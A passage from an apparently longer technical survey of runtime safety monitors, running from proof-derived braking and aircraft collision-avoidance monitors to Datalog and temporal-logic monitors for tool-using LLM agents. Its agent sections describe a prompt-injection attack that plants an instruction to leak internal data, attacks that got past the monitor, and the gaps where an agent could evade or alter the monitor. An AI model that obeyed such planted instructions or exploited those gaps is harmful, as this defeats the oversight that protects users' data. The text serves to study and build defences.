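The check succeeds only if no obstacle is faster than assumed, so a monitor stops the robot if it observes a speed above the assumed maximum. In one example from Aniculaesei and colleagues, the assumed maximum is 0.2 and an obstacle moves at 0.25. While the robot brakes, this obstacle travels 25% farther than assumed. If the monitor detects the speed only when the robot is about to brake anyway, the buffer has to cover the extra distance. They set the buffer's size by experiment.

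## Braking robots and aircraft: monitors derived from a proof about motion

Machin and colleagues had to calculate their robot's safety margin outside the model, and Aniculaesei and colleagues set part of theirs by experiment. Both margins depend on how far a machine travels while it brakes. André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University includes the machine's motion in the proof, so the margin is part of the theorem and engineers can derive the monitor from that theorem.

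### Discrete decisions and continuous motion

A hybrid system is a mathematical model that combines discrete steps, such as a computer's decision to brake, with continuous change, such as the motion that follows. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) writes these models as "hybrid programs", which resemble ordinary programs but can contain differential equations. For example, v′ = a means that the speed v changes at the rate a. A hybrid program can also leave choices open, which is useful when nobody knows what a pilot or another driver will do.

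Differential dynamic logic is a language for statements about hybrid programs. If α is a hybrid program, [α]S means that S holds after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩S means that S holds after at least one. A typical safety theorem has the form

A → [α]S

which means that if the assumptions A hold at the start, then S holds wherever α may lead. A run may stop at any moment, so the theorem also covers every moment along the way.

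KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. It breaks a statement about a hybrid program into statements about smaller pieces, until only arithmetic remains. Users usually have to supply the invariants. In *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bohrer and Platzer (2021) compare this approach with tools that automatically calculate which states a system can reach. SpaceEx handles more than 100 variables but requires nearly linear equations. Flow* accepts other equations but proves safety only over a limited time span. KeYmaera X has neither restriction, but it needs more human help.

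Attempting a proof often exposes missing assumptions. In Platzer's example, someone drops a ball from height H and claims that it always stays between the ground and H. The claim is false as stated, because the ball might start out moving upward and rise above H. It becomes provable once the theorem assumes, among other things, that the ball starts at rest.

### The gap a vehicle needs

Suppose a vehicle drives straight towards a wall at speed v. Its brakes slow it at a rate B, its motor accelerates it at a rate of at most A, and its software makes a new decision at least every T seconds. Before the software accelerates, the gap to the wall must be large enough for the vehicle to speed up until the next decision and then stop:

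- While it accelerates for T seconds, the vehicle covers T·v + A·T²/2 and reaches the speed v + A·T.
- While it brakes, it covers (v + A·T)²/(2B).

The sum of the two distances is the required gap G:

G = v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(A·T²/2 + T·v)

For v = 10 m/s, B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the vehicle covers 1.01 metres while accelerating and 10.40 metres while braking, so G is 11.41 metres.

With d for the gap, the hybrid program is

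( (a := −B ∪ (?d ≥ G; a := ∗; ?−B ≤ a ≤ A)); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T} )∗

The symbol ∪ stands for a choice. The software can always brake, and if d ≥ G, it can instead pick any acceleration between −B and A. The vehicle then moves for up to T seconds without going backwards. The final star means that these steps can repeat any number of times.

The proof uses the invariant d ≥ v²/(2B), which means the vehicle can still stop in time. While the vehicle brakes, d shrinks at the rate v. The braking distance v²/(2B) shrinks at the same rate, because v falls at the rate B, so the difference between them stays constant and the invariant continues to hold. If the software chooses another acceleration, the condition d ≥ G ensures the invariant holds for the next T seconds. So if the invariant holds at the start, it always holds, and the vehicle never hits the wall.

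*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves theorems of this kind for robots that also steer. A, B and T remain symbols in the proofs, so each theorem covers all robots of its type, and engineers only have to insert the values for their own robot.

Safety is harder to define when obstacles move, because they can hit even a stationary robot. "Passive safety" allows a collision only when the robot has stopped, which is also what Aniculaesei and colleagues required of their delivery robot. If an obstacle can approach at speed V, the required gap grows by V times the time the vehicle needs to stop. But a passively safe robot may still stop right in front of a cyclist. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove "passive friendly" safety, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to brake. This theorem needs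 additional assumptions about how quickly the others react and how well they brake.

The formula also shows what each weakness costs in distance:

| Situation | Required gap |
|---|---|
| example above | 11.41 m |
| decisions every 0.5 s | 17.35 m |
| brakes that achieve only 4 m/s² | 14.02 m |
| obstacle approaching at up to 1.5 m/s | 14.62 m |
| errors of up to 0.2 m in the gap and 0.1 m/s in the speed | 11.83 m |

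Mitsch and colleagues also prove that their robots can still reach a goal and pass through intersections. These proofs serve the same purpose as the permissiveness check in the Toulouse method.

### ModelPlex: two monitors from one proof

The theorem is about a model, but the real vehicle may run a complicated, unverified controller on a floor that nobody has measured. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method, built into KeYmaera X, for generating monitors that compare the real vehicle with the model. The monitors work in a Simplex arrangement, with the model's own safe action, here braking, as the fallback.

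A monitor that checks only the distance to an obstacle may raise its alarm too late, as the half-metre monitor did in Drona's simulations. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) therefore argue in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that a vehicle's monitor has to check the stopping distance instead.

ModelPlex checks whether the model α has a run that leads from the state x before a step to the state x⁺ after it. In the logic, this is the formula ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺). Searching for such a run while the vehicle moves would take too long, so KeYmaera X reduces the formula to an arithmetic condition beforehand and proves that whenever the condition holds, the model has such a run.

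For the controller's part of the model, the result is the controller monitor. It checks each decision before the vehicle carries it out. In the braking example, it accepts an acceleration a⁺ if

a⁺ = −B ∨ (d ≥ G ∧ −B ≤ a⁺ ≤ A)

The model monitor compares successive measurements to check that the vehicle's motion fits the model. It can do this loosely, by checking only that at most T seconds have passed and that the invariant d ≥ v²/(2B) still holds. Suppose the controller keeps asking for full acceleration, and the floor is either dry, as the model assumes, or so wet that the brakes achieve only 4 m/s²:

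| Time | Speed | Gap | v²/(2B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 10.0 m/s | 11.60 m | 10.00 m | G is 11.41 m, so the vehicle may accelerate |
| 0.1 s | 10.2 m/s | 10.59 m | 10.40 m | G is now 11.85 m, so the monitor orders braking |
| 0.2 s, dry | 9.7 m/s | 9.60 m | 9.41 m | the motion fits the model |
| 0.2 s, wet | 9.8 m/s | 9.59 m | 9.60 m | the invariant fails, and the model monitor raises an alarm |

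On the wet floor, the monitor raises the alarm at the first measurement after the brakes engage, when the vehicle needs 12 metres to stop and has less than 10. The fallback is to brake, which the vehicle is already doing, so it hits the wall at about 4.4 m/s.

Mitsch and Platzer's theorems allow for this. Suppose somebody has proved A → [α∗]S with an invariant J, and A holds when the system starts. In outline:

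- As long as the monitors find that every step fits the model, S holds.
- If the controller makes a bad decision and the fallback replaces it before it takes effect, J still holds afterwards, provided that the motion follows the model.
- If the motion departs from the model, the fallback preserves J only if it acts from the moment the departure begins.

A monitor that takes measurements at intervals cannot meet the last condition exactly. Engineers therefore need a limit on how far the system's actual behavior can deviate from the model between two measurements, and a margin large enough to cover that deviation. Without such a limit, Mitsch and Platzer promise only "best-effort mitigation" as early as possible.

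A stricter model monitor could have given more warning. Suppose the vehicle had braked briefly on the same floor when the wall was still 30 metres away. The loose monitor would have raised no alarm, because 30 metres is far more than the invariant requires. A monitor that also compared the loss of speed with the model would have detected a drop of 0.4 m/s instead of the predicted 0.5, while the vehicle still had plenty of room to stop. But it would also raise alarms over harmless differences, such as a slight uphill slope that slows the vehicle faster than predicted.

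### Sensor error

All of this assumes the measurements are correct. The 2018 paper extends the method to sensors and actuators with bounded errors. The monitor's condition must then hold for every true state compatible with the readings, which is why the gap in the earlier table grows from 11.41 to 11.83 metres. Some quantities cannot be measured directly. For example, a vehicle has no sensor for how slippery the floor is, so the monitor has to infer it from changes in speed.

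The guarantee covers only errors within the stated bounds, and the model monitor does not detect all errors outside them. Suppose a badly mounted scanner always reports the wall as 2 metres farther away than it is. When the vehicle drives 1 metre towards the wall, the reported gap also shrinks by 1 metre. This motion fits the model, so the monitor raises no alarm and the vehicle may hit the wall. To detect the error, engineers would need a second sensor or a landmark at a known distance.

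### VeriPhy: from the formulas to machine code

The monitors' formulas use real numbers, which computers can only approximate. *VeriPhy*, by Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), extends the proof to machine code. Its example is a robot in a corridor that can drive at up to V metres per second and makes a decision at least every ε seconds. The robot may drive only if the nearest obstacle is at least ε·V metres away.

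VeriPhy works in three stages:

1. KeYmaera X generates a "sandbox", a program that contains the two monitors and the fallback. It also proves that the sandbox keeps the robot safe in the model, whatever the untrusted controller does.
2. The sandbox replaces each real number with an interval between two 32-bit integers. Bohrer and colleagues proved in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL that this is sound. A comparison can now be true, false or unknown. If the robot needs 50 units of distance and the interval runs from 49 to 51, the answer is unknown, and the sandbox stops the robot.
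3. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates the sandbox into machine code for ARM or x64 processors.

Unlike CopilotVerifier's proof, VeriPhy's covers rounding errors and the final machine code. A separate checker, verified in Isabelle/HOL, rechecks KeYmaera X's proofs, so KeYmaera X is not a single point of failure. The recheck takes 6.5 seconds for the corridor robot.

The trusted base still includes the two other provers, some definitions that Bohrer and colleagues translated between them by hand, the solver for real arithmetic, and whatever prevents the untrusted controller from overwriting the sandbox's memory. Engineers have to write the six functions that connect the sandbox to the outside world themselves, including those that read the sensors and drive the motors. The proof assumes that the sensor function returns the true values. Intervals could in principle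 represent sensor error, but VeriPhy uses them only for rounding.

Bohrer and colleagues chose a loose model monitor because real sensor readings never match an exact trajectory. After t seconds at speed v, the monitor requires only that the remaining distance be at least v·(ε − t), which is enough to keep driving until the next decision. If this check fails, the sandbox ends its control loop and calls unverified recovery code written by the robot's engineers.

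They tried the result on commodity robot hardware. The 32-bit numbers were precise enough because the sensors have limited range and precision. In the model, the robot can change speed instantly, which was a reasonable approximation because the robot drove slowly relative to its braking power. The experiments show that the whole chain from proof to machine code works on a real robot, but they are weak evidence about fast vehicles, for which braking distance matters most. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work by Bohrer and others applied the approach to robots that follow waypoints and extended it to a wider range of models.

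### Checking an aircraft collision-avoidance system

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to prevent collisions between aircraft. It is a runtime monitor that can only advise. It tracks nearby aircraft and, if necessary, tells the pilot to climb, descend or avoid doing either. Its rules come from an optimisation program, which weighed the probability of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alarms and stored the results in a huge table of scores. The system looks up the current situation in the table and interpolates between the nearest entries.

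Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the system's developers to check this table. They defined a collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They could not prove that collisions never happen, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help. The table also has far too many entries to prove each one separately.

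They first worked out, for each kind of advice, the region in which it is safe. Suppose the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches this rate. The lowest path that satisfies this is a curve followed by a straight climb, and any pilot who follows the advice stays on or above it. Let r be the horizontal distance to the other aircraft, r_v the speed at which this distance shrinks, h the other aircraft's relative height and h(t) the height of the lowest path after t seconds, also relative to the other aircraft's motion. For an encounter with another aircraft below this path, the advice is safe if, at every time t,

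|r − r_v·t| > 500 ∨ h − h(t) < −100

The condition is that the other aircraft is more than 100 feet below the lowest path whenever the two are close horizontally. Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove that no collision can occur if all advice satisfies this condition. They also proved the condition equivalent to a longer formula that doesn't contain "at every time t" and that a computer can evaluate with simple arithmetic.

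They then evaluated the longer formula at all 648,591,384,375 points of the table. With a three-second delay before the pilot reacts, about 15.2 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the table's advice was potentially unsafe although safe advice existed. With an immediate reaction, the share was 2.4%. The remaining points include situations in which no advice was provably safe, so they cannot all be counted as points where ACAS X is safe.

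In one counterexample, an aircraft climbs at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 1,200 feet above it, descends at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and approach at 180 feet per second, so they meet after about 22 seconds. Without advice, they would pass through the same altitude well before then and be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they met. ACAS X causes a collision by advising the pilot of the climbing aircraft not to climb. That aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet, and the other descends to within 67 feet of its altitude as they meet.

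The developers traced this behaviour largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table and began to improve them. In other counterexamples, ACAS X gave no advice when it should have. In one, another aircraft was descending from 1,000 feet above, 150 feet away horizontally. If the pilot began to climb during the next second, even the strongest advice to descend would come too late. Jeannin and colleagues turned counterexamples into simulation tests and report that discussing them with the developers had already led to design improvements.

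Many of the 15 billion counterexamples are probably harmless. In the model, the pilot follows a piece of advice forever, whereas ACAS X would often correct it a few seconds later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the proof to advice that a later message can still make safe.

The check also misses some dangers. It covers only the points in the table, and interpolating between them can produce advice that appears at none of the surrounding points. It leaves out the corrections ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground. It also assumes that the sensors are perfect and, above all, that the other aircraft flies in a straight line.

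In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) removed the last assumption by treating the encounter as a game. They proved that the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, no matter when or how the other pilot changes course or climb rate. The proof requires limits on the other aircraft, since nobody can guarantee an escape from one that is more manoeuvrable.

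Jeannin and colleagues also suggested using the safe regions during flight. A ModelPlex monitor could check each piece of advice and replace any that is unsafe, so one monitor would check another. In 2015 the developers were still discussing this and two alternatives. Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues later built a controller that chooses among sequences of actions with proven safety conditions, and tried it as a safety controller for ACAS X (*Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*). *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the original theorem as a test case to show how engineers can rewrite a verified model without repeating the whole proof.

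### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs of this kind for AI in general. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), propose building powerful AI so that it provably meets requirements set by people, and expect AI itself to help with the proofs. David Dalrymple and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), name three components that such a guarantee needs:

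- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

For the braking theorem, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits A, B and T; the specification is that the gap never falls below zero; and the verifier is KeYmaera X.

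In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that no available model of the world is accurate enough to support strong guarantees about what an AI will do in it.

The proofs about vehicles avoid part of this objection because their models don't have to predict what will happen. The theorem about ACAS X covers every pilot who pulls up at least as hard as the advice requires, so nobody needs to know how hard a particular pilot will pull up. The braking theorem covers every controller that respects the required gap. A model is good enough for such a proof if reality stays within its limits, and engineers can widen those limits by accepting a known trade-off, such as the extra 2.6 metres for weaker brakes.

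However, they have to know which quantities need limits. For a vehicle, these follow from physics, and the list is short. For an AI that might persuade someone to do something harmful, nobody has such a list or a number that plays the role of B, so Dickson's objection seems right for harms of this kind. Even for aircraft, where the physics is simple, the first proofs had to assume that the other aircraft would not turn.

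With a model monitor, people don't have to assume that the model is right, because they get a warning when the system's measured behaviour departs from it. But the warning may come too late, as on the wet floor, or not at all, as with the badly mounted scanner. Even a timely warning doesn't guarantee a safe response. Bohrer and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee the fallback's safety once the physical assumptions have failed, because the proof that the fallback is safe relies on those assumptions. A model monitor is therefore most useful where departures develop slowly, show up in the measurements and leave time for a response that is safe even if the model is wrong. A slow robot that can stop meets these conditions better than an airliner.

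Platzer describes combining this approach with machine learning. A learning controller may choose any action that the monitor allows. When the system leaves the region that the model describes well, the controller tries to steer it back. This is a sensible response to an inaccurate model, but the safety theorem does not cover the time spent outside that region.

In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the components of such guarantees. Since then, the wider field has advanced much faster on proofs than on world models. AI systems can now write millions of lines of machine-checked proof, as the work on Signal showed, which supports Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation. But Zheng and colleagues' 2026 research agenda still lists trustworthy world models as an open problem. A robot that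 uses a neural network to recognise objects has to build its model from uncertain perceptions, and any errors carry over into the model. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that the monitor does not treat a guess as a fact. Similarly, VeriPhy lets the fallback take over when the result of a comparison is unknown.

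## AI agents: checking tool calls against temporal and relational policies

A monitor for a software agent can usually prevent an action completely by refusing a tool call, whereas a monitor for a vehicle needs a model of motion because the vehicle keeps moving while it brakes. Deciding which calls to refuse is difficult because the same call can be harmless or harmful depending on what happened before it. For example, sending an email that summarises a public document is harmless, but the email may be a leak if it contains a secret file.

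A language model only produces text. A program around the model looks for tool calls in that text, runs the corresponding functions and adds the results to the model's next input. The monitor, which sits inside this program or just outside it, suspends each recognised call before it runs, evaluates the policy and then either lets the function run or returns a refusal. The model receives the refusal like any other result and can try something else.

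Designers can therefore treat the agent as a black box that may attempt anything, much like the Dolev–Yao attacker. If a malicious document tricks the agent into trying to send an email, designers don't need to model why it worked. The monitor only needs to intercept the email before it is sent and have a record of what the agent had read.

### FORGE: labels on a graph of events

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor whose policies can refer to everything that may have influenced a tool call. FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results as the nodes of a graph, and draws an edge from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. For example, it draws an edge from every message in the model's input to the message the model produces.

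Engineers write the policy in Datalog, a rule language originally developed for querying databases. The main example in the paper, slightly reworded, has five rules:

- Tainted(e) if UntrustedInput(e)
- Tainted(e) if DependsOn(e, d) and Tainted(d)
- HasSecret(e) if SensitiveInput(e)
- HasSecret(e) if DependsOn(e, d) and HasSecret(d)
- Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)

The first four rules attach two labels, "untrusted" and "secret", and pass them on along the edges of the graph. The last refuses any external message that carries both. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an attacker:

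| Event | What happens | Untrusted | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | a system message configures the agent | – | – |
| v1 | the user asks for the summary | – | – |
| v2 | the agent calls a tool to read the vendor's document | – | – |
| v3 | the file system returns the document | yes, at source | – |
| v4 | the agent calls a tool to read an internal file | from v3 | – |
| v5 | the file system returns the secret contents | from v4 | yes, at source |
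| v6 | the agent tries to email an outside address | from v5 | from v5 |

FORGE derives Deny(v6) and blocks the email. If the agent had not read the internal file, the same email would have carried only the "untrusted" label, and this rule would not have blocked it.

The labels are deliberately cautious. The internal file at v5 counts as untrusted only because the agent requested it after reading the vendor's document, even though nobody has tampered with the file. After v5, the rule would block every further external email in the same conversation, even a harmless one. Some overblocking of this kind is unavoidable because, by Schneider's result on information flow, a monitor can enforce an information-flow policy only by enforcing a stricter one.

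The rule also allows some accidental leaks. If an agent reads the secret file and emails it to a customer because of a misunderstanding, the message has the "secret" label but not the "untrusted" one, so the rule lets it through. The rule protects against attackers who plant instructions in documents, and a company that also worries about honest mistakes needs another rule.

A graph is more precise than a log when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent reads a secret file while another reads a vendor's document and then emails the vendor. A log shows both reads before the email, but the graph shows that the email depends only on the vendor's document, unless the agents have exchanged messages. One of FORGE's case studies uses the graph for approvals. Five specialised agents assess the side effects of drugs, and one of them may query a US government database only after registering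 for access. Each registration counts only for the session in which the agent obtained it. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it.

### Why evaluation always ends

A monitor that holds up a call must eventually reach a decision. Datalog guarantees this because its rules cannot create new objects. The example has seven events and two labels, so the rules can derive at most 14 label facts. The evaluator applies the rules in rounds and stops when a round adds no new facts. It would stop even if the graph contained a cycle.

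An evaluator can correctly apply a rule such as "deny a protected call if it has no approval" only after it has found all the approvals. FORGE therefore uses "stratified" negation, which forbids a fact from depending on its own absence. This lets the evaluator finish one layer of rules before the next layer uses "not". The result is unique, and the evaluation time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts.

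In FORGE, as in Cedar, a denial overrides any permission. If the rules produce neither, a default applies. In a test with 32 agents at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds on the server. The argument for termination covers only the rules themselves, so engineers have to make sure that any outside functions the rules call, for instance to process strings or classify text, also return.

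### What FORGE has to trust

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy denies it, on two conditions: every relevant action passes through the monitor, and the facts given to the policy are true. The trusted base therefore includes

- the wrappers that FORGE adds to the agent's program, which intercept actions and record events;
- the service that stores the graph;
- the monitor and Soufflé, the program that evaluates the rules;
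- facts from elsewhere, such as which files are secret, which addresses are external and who is logged in;
- the policy.

The wrappers are probably the weakest part. They cover the points where several common agent frameworks run tools, and two widely used libraries for web requests. Code that opens a network connection any other way is not monitored. Palumbo and colleagues also exclude policies that would let the agent alter the monitor or the state of its process. An agent with permission to run arbitrary code inside the same program might make such changes, which is a reason to combine FORGE with a sandbox.

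The monitor could also miss a label if it decided before the latest events reached the graph, just as the two processes in the TLA+ example missed each other's updates. FORGE numbers the updates and delays each decision until the evaluator has received everything the action depends on. This protection can fail if a wrapped function starts parallel tasks that send their own messages.

### FORGE on AgentDojo

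AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies on it, with GPT-4o as the agent. The information-flow policy, taken from the FIDES system, blocks any consequential call once the agent's context contains untrusted content, and any disclosure of confidential data to someone without clearance. The provenance policy checks the source of each argument in a call. If a user asks the agent to email Ana a summary of a web page, the information-flow policy blocks the email because the agent has read the page, but the provenance policy can allow it because Ana's address comes from the user.

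Each configuration went through 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, five times over. In the runs below, the agent's program also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence that comes with the benchmark:

| Configuration | Attacks scored as successful | Attacks that took effect | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | 14.1% | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
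| list of permitted tools, chosen by a language model | 3.1% | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6% | 0.3% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 0.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The first two columns differ because AgentDojo counts one attack on the messaging service Slack as successful when the agent attempts certain calls, even though FORGE refused all of them. The attacks that did take effect under FORGE (10 of 4,745 with the provenance policy) all aimed to make the agent recommend the attacker's hotel in its final answer. The agent can do that without a tool, so the monitor had no call to refuse.

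The security figures are good, but the test used the benchmark's own attacks, and an attacker who had studied the rules might do better. The test also used only the policy from FIDES and left out the original system's planner, which hides untrusted results from the model, so the 33% does not measure FIDES as a whole. Both policies greatly reduce the number of tasks completed.

One provenance rule applies when a user asks the agent to delete the largest file. Suppose the store's listing shows file 7 at 40 megabytes and file 9 at 25. The request doesn't contain the name "7", so the monitor finds the largest file in the listing and checks whether the agent chose it. Once file 7 is gone, however, a new listing shows file 9 as the largest, and an agent that listed the files again could delete that one too. Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a second rule, which refuses the deletion if any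 listing in the context shows a different file as the largest.

They also had a language model translate an airline's written policy into Datalog five times. A second step compared each translation with a language model's judgement of recorded decisions and revised the translation until the two agreed on every decision. Yet on new tasks, the success rate ranged from 67% to 100%. Most failures came from one task in which the monitor refused a legitimate cancellation. The recorded runs contained only three attempted cancellations, all of which violated the policy, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have handled them correctly. Recordings used to test a translated policy should therefore include actions the monitor ought to allow.

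### Agent-C: checking a call as the model writes it

FORGE's rules have no operators for time. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C around rules about order, such as "before" and "after". One of their rules for an online shop requires the agent to identify a customer before it opens an order. In simplified form, Agent-C translates this rule into first-order logic as

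∀t. call(t) = open order x ⟹ ∃t′ < t. call(t′) = find customer ∧ result(t′) = owner(x)

Whenever the agent opens an order, an earlier lookup must have returned the customer who owns it. The tool's developers provide small read-only functions that fetch the owner from the shop's database.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and gives the SMT solver Z3 this question:

Is there a complete run that begins with this trace and satisfies every rule?

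| Trace so far | Proposed call | Such a run exists? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | open Sofia's order | no | reject |
| a lookup returned Sofia | open Sofia's order | yes | allow |
| a lookup returned Sofia | open another customer's order | no | reject |

Agent-C permits a call only if the solver finds a solution, whereas with Cedar a solution reveals a problem in the policy. If the solver times out, Agent-C rejects the call, so a slow solver hinders the agent's work but does not let a violation through.

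Agent-C cannot force an agent to take an action that a rule requires later. Under the rule "after opening a file, close it", Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent could still close it later. If the agent then tries to finish without closing the file, the solver finds no compliant way to end there, and Agent-C ends the session with an error. The theorem that every run complies therefore covers only runs that end normally.

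With an open-weight model, Agent-C has access to the probabilities of the next words and controls generation directly, so it can intervene while the model is still writing. It checks the type of each argument as it appears and discards only that argument if the type is wrong. Once the arguments are complete, it runs the solver. If the solver rejects the call, Agent-C goes back to the point before the tool's name and lets the model generate another call. Commercial models do not offer this access, so if a call fails a check, Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. In both cases, no call reaches a tool before the solver has accepted it.

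Kamath and colleagues prove by hand that if a trace complies with the rules and Agent-C returns a call, the trace with that call added also complies. The proof assumes that Z3 is correct and that no other process changes the database. The second assumption may fail in a busy shop, where somebody could alter an order between the check and the call.

### What the 100% measures

Kamath and colleagues report that Agent-C conformed to the policy in 100% of runs with every model they tried on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in 93% of ordinary retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks, although the policy was in its prompt. In one run, it tried to send a refund to the PayPal account of a customer who had paid by credit card.

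Kamath and colleagues encoded the benchmark's English policies as formal rules for Agent-C to enforce, and computed conformance by analysing the finished traces. To the extent that the analysis relies on the same reading of the policies, their theorem predicts the 100% result. The result is then evidence that the program works as designed, but little evidence that the rules match the English policies.

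The English refund rule allows a refund to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card", which Kamath and colleagues take to mean a card in the customer's own account. The printed formula, however, accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", without checking whose card it is or whether it exists. Another rule or the refund tool may well check this, but a conformance score based on the formula alone would count a refund to a stranger's gift card as compliant. The identification rule has a similar limit because one of the permitted lookups needs only an email address, so anyone who knows Sofia's address can pass as her.

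### ProbGuard: a warning before the violation

FORGE and Agent-C intervene only when the agent proposes a forbidden call. This is early enough to stop an email, but some dangers build up gradually. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The pan may already be burning by the time the robot breaks this rule.

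ProbGuard uses past runs to model how an agent's situation tends to develop. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on", which reduce each moment of a run to one of a small number of states. ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

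A chain for the stove could have three states: "off" (the stove is off and the task is over), "away" (the robot has left and the stove is on) and "unsafe" (the robot has been away too long). Suppose that in 100 recorded steps from "away", the robot was still away 60 times, the stove was off 34 times and the state was unsafe 6 times. Let p be the probability that a robot in "away" never reaches "unsafe". Then

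p = 0.60 × p + 0.34 × 1 + 0.06 × 0

so p = 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85. If the engineers have set the threshold at 0.9, ProbGuard raises an alarm as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen.

This small chain does not record how long the robot has been away, so it gives the same 0.85 whether the robot left one minute ago or nine. Engineers can fix this by splitting "away" into one state for each minute. ProbGuard does something similar for traffic laws with deadlines by including a countdown in the state.

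Rare events may also be absent from the counts. If the robot had never reached "unsafe" in the 100 steps, the counts alone would give p = 1. ProbGuard therefore normally adds one imaginary observation to every physically possible transition. With 60 steps to "away", 40 to "off" and none to "unsafe", this gives p = 41/42, or about 0.98.

### What a learned model can guarantee

A proof about the deletion monitor covers every agent. A learned chain can carry only a statistical guarantee, in a form known as "probably approximately correct". If p is the true probability of staying safe and p̂ the computed one, then

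Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

If ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that a collection of training runs will produce a chain whose answer is within 0.03 of the true value. If the computed value is 0.85, the engineers can be fairly confident that the true value is between 0.82 and 0.88, but they still won't know what will happen in any particular run.

This guarantee holds only if the agent's behaviour follows a Markov chain over the chosen states, the training runs resemble the situations in which people will use the agent, and every state is visited often enough. A new language model, or an attacker who steers the agent into unusual behaviour, can invalidate the old counts. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their driving experiments, with 30 recorded runs per scenario, fall well below the required number of visits, so the driving results are only empirical.

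Those experiments used Apollo, a self-driving system that contains no language model. ProbGuard gave some warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At the most lenient of three thresholds, the average warning ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, and the shortest would leave a driver no time to react. Stricter thresholds gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning in one scenario.

After raising an alarm, ProbGuard can either halt the agent or add a warning to its prompt, which the model may not follow. In tests with household agents, such warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%. A sensible arrangement would probably use ProbGuard for early warnings and a strict monitor to block the forbidden action.

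### A formal policy is not a proved monitor

People describe many of these systems as offering "formal guarantees", which can mean that the policy has an exact mathematical meaning or that somebody has proved that the monitor's code enforces it. A monitor can have the first property without the second. If a bug in one of FORGE's wrappers dropped the edges that lead back to the vendor's document, the email at v6 would lose its "untrusted" label and be sent, even though the policy was precise and correct.

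AgentSpec, an earlier system by some of ProbGuard's developers, makes policies easy to write. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response, so engineers can choose a different fallback for each one. But according to Kamath and colleagues, the rules cannot refer to the state behind the tools, such as who owns an order, and AgentSpec does not formally guarantee that they are enforced.

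VeriGuard (2025) adds a proof that the policy code meets a formal specification. A language model writes the policy as code, and a verifier checks it before the agent starts work. During the run, the monitor applies the checked code to each proposed action. However, the specification still depends on an interpretation of what the user wants, and the surrounding monitor must still be trusted.

Contract-based supervision borrows an old idea from programming, the contract, which states what must be true before a function runs (the precondition) and what the function must ensure afterwards (the postcondition). Agent-C's refund rule is a precondition. A postcondition checks the tool, for example by confirming that the refund went to the requested account. This check can expose a faulty tool and stop the next step, but it runs too late to prevent the payment.

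With some monitors from earlier sections for comparison, the guarantees look like this:

| System | Policy or specification | What the proof or argument covers |
|---|---|---|
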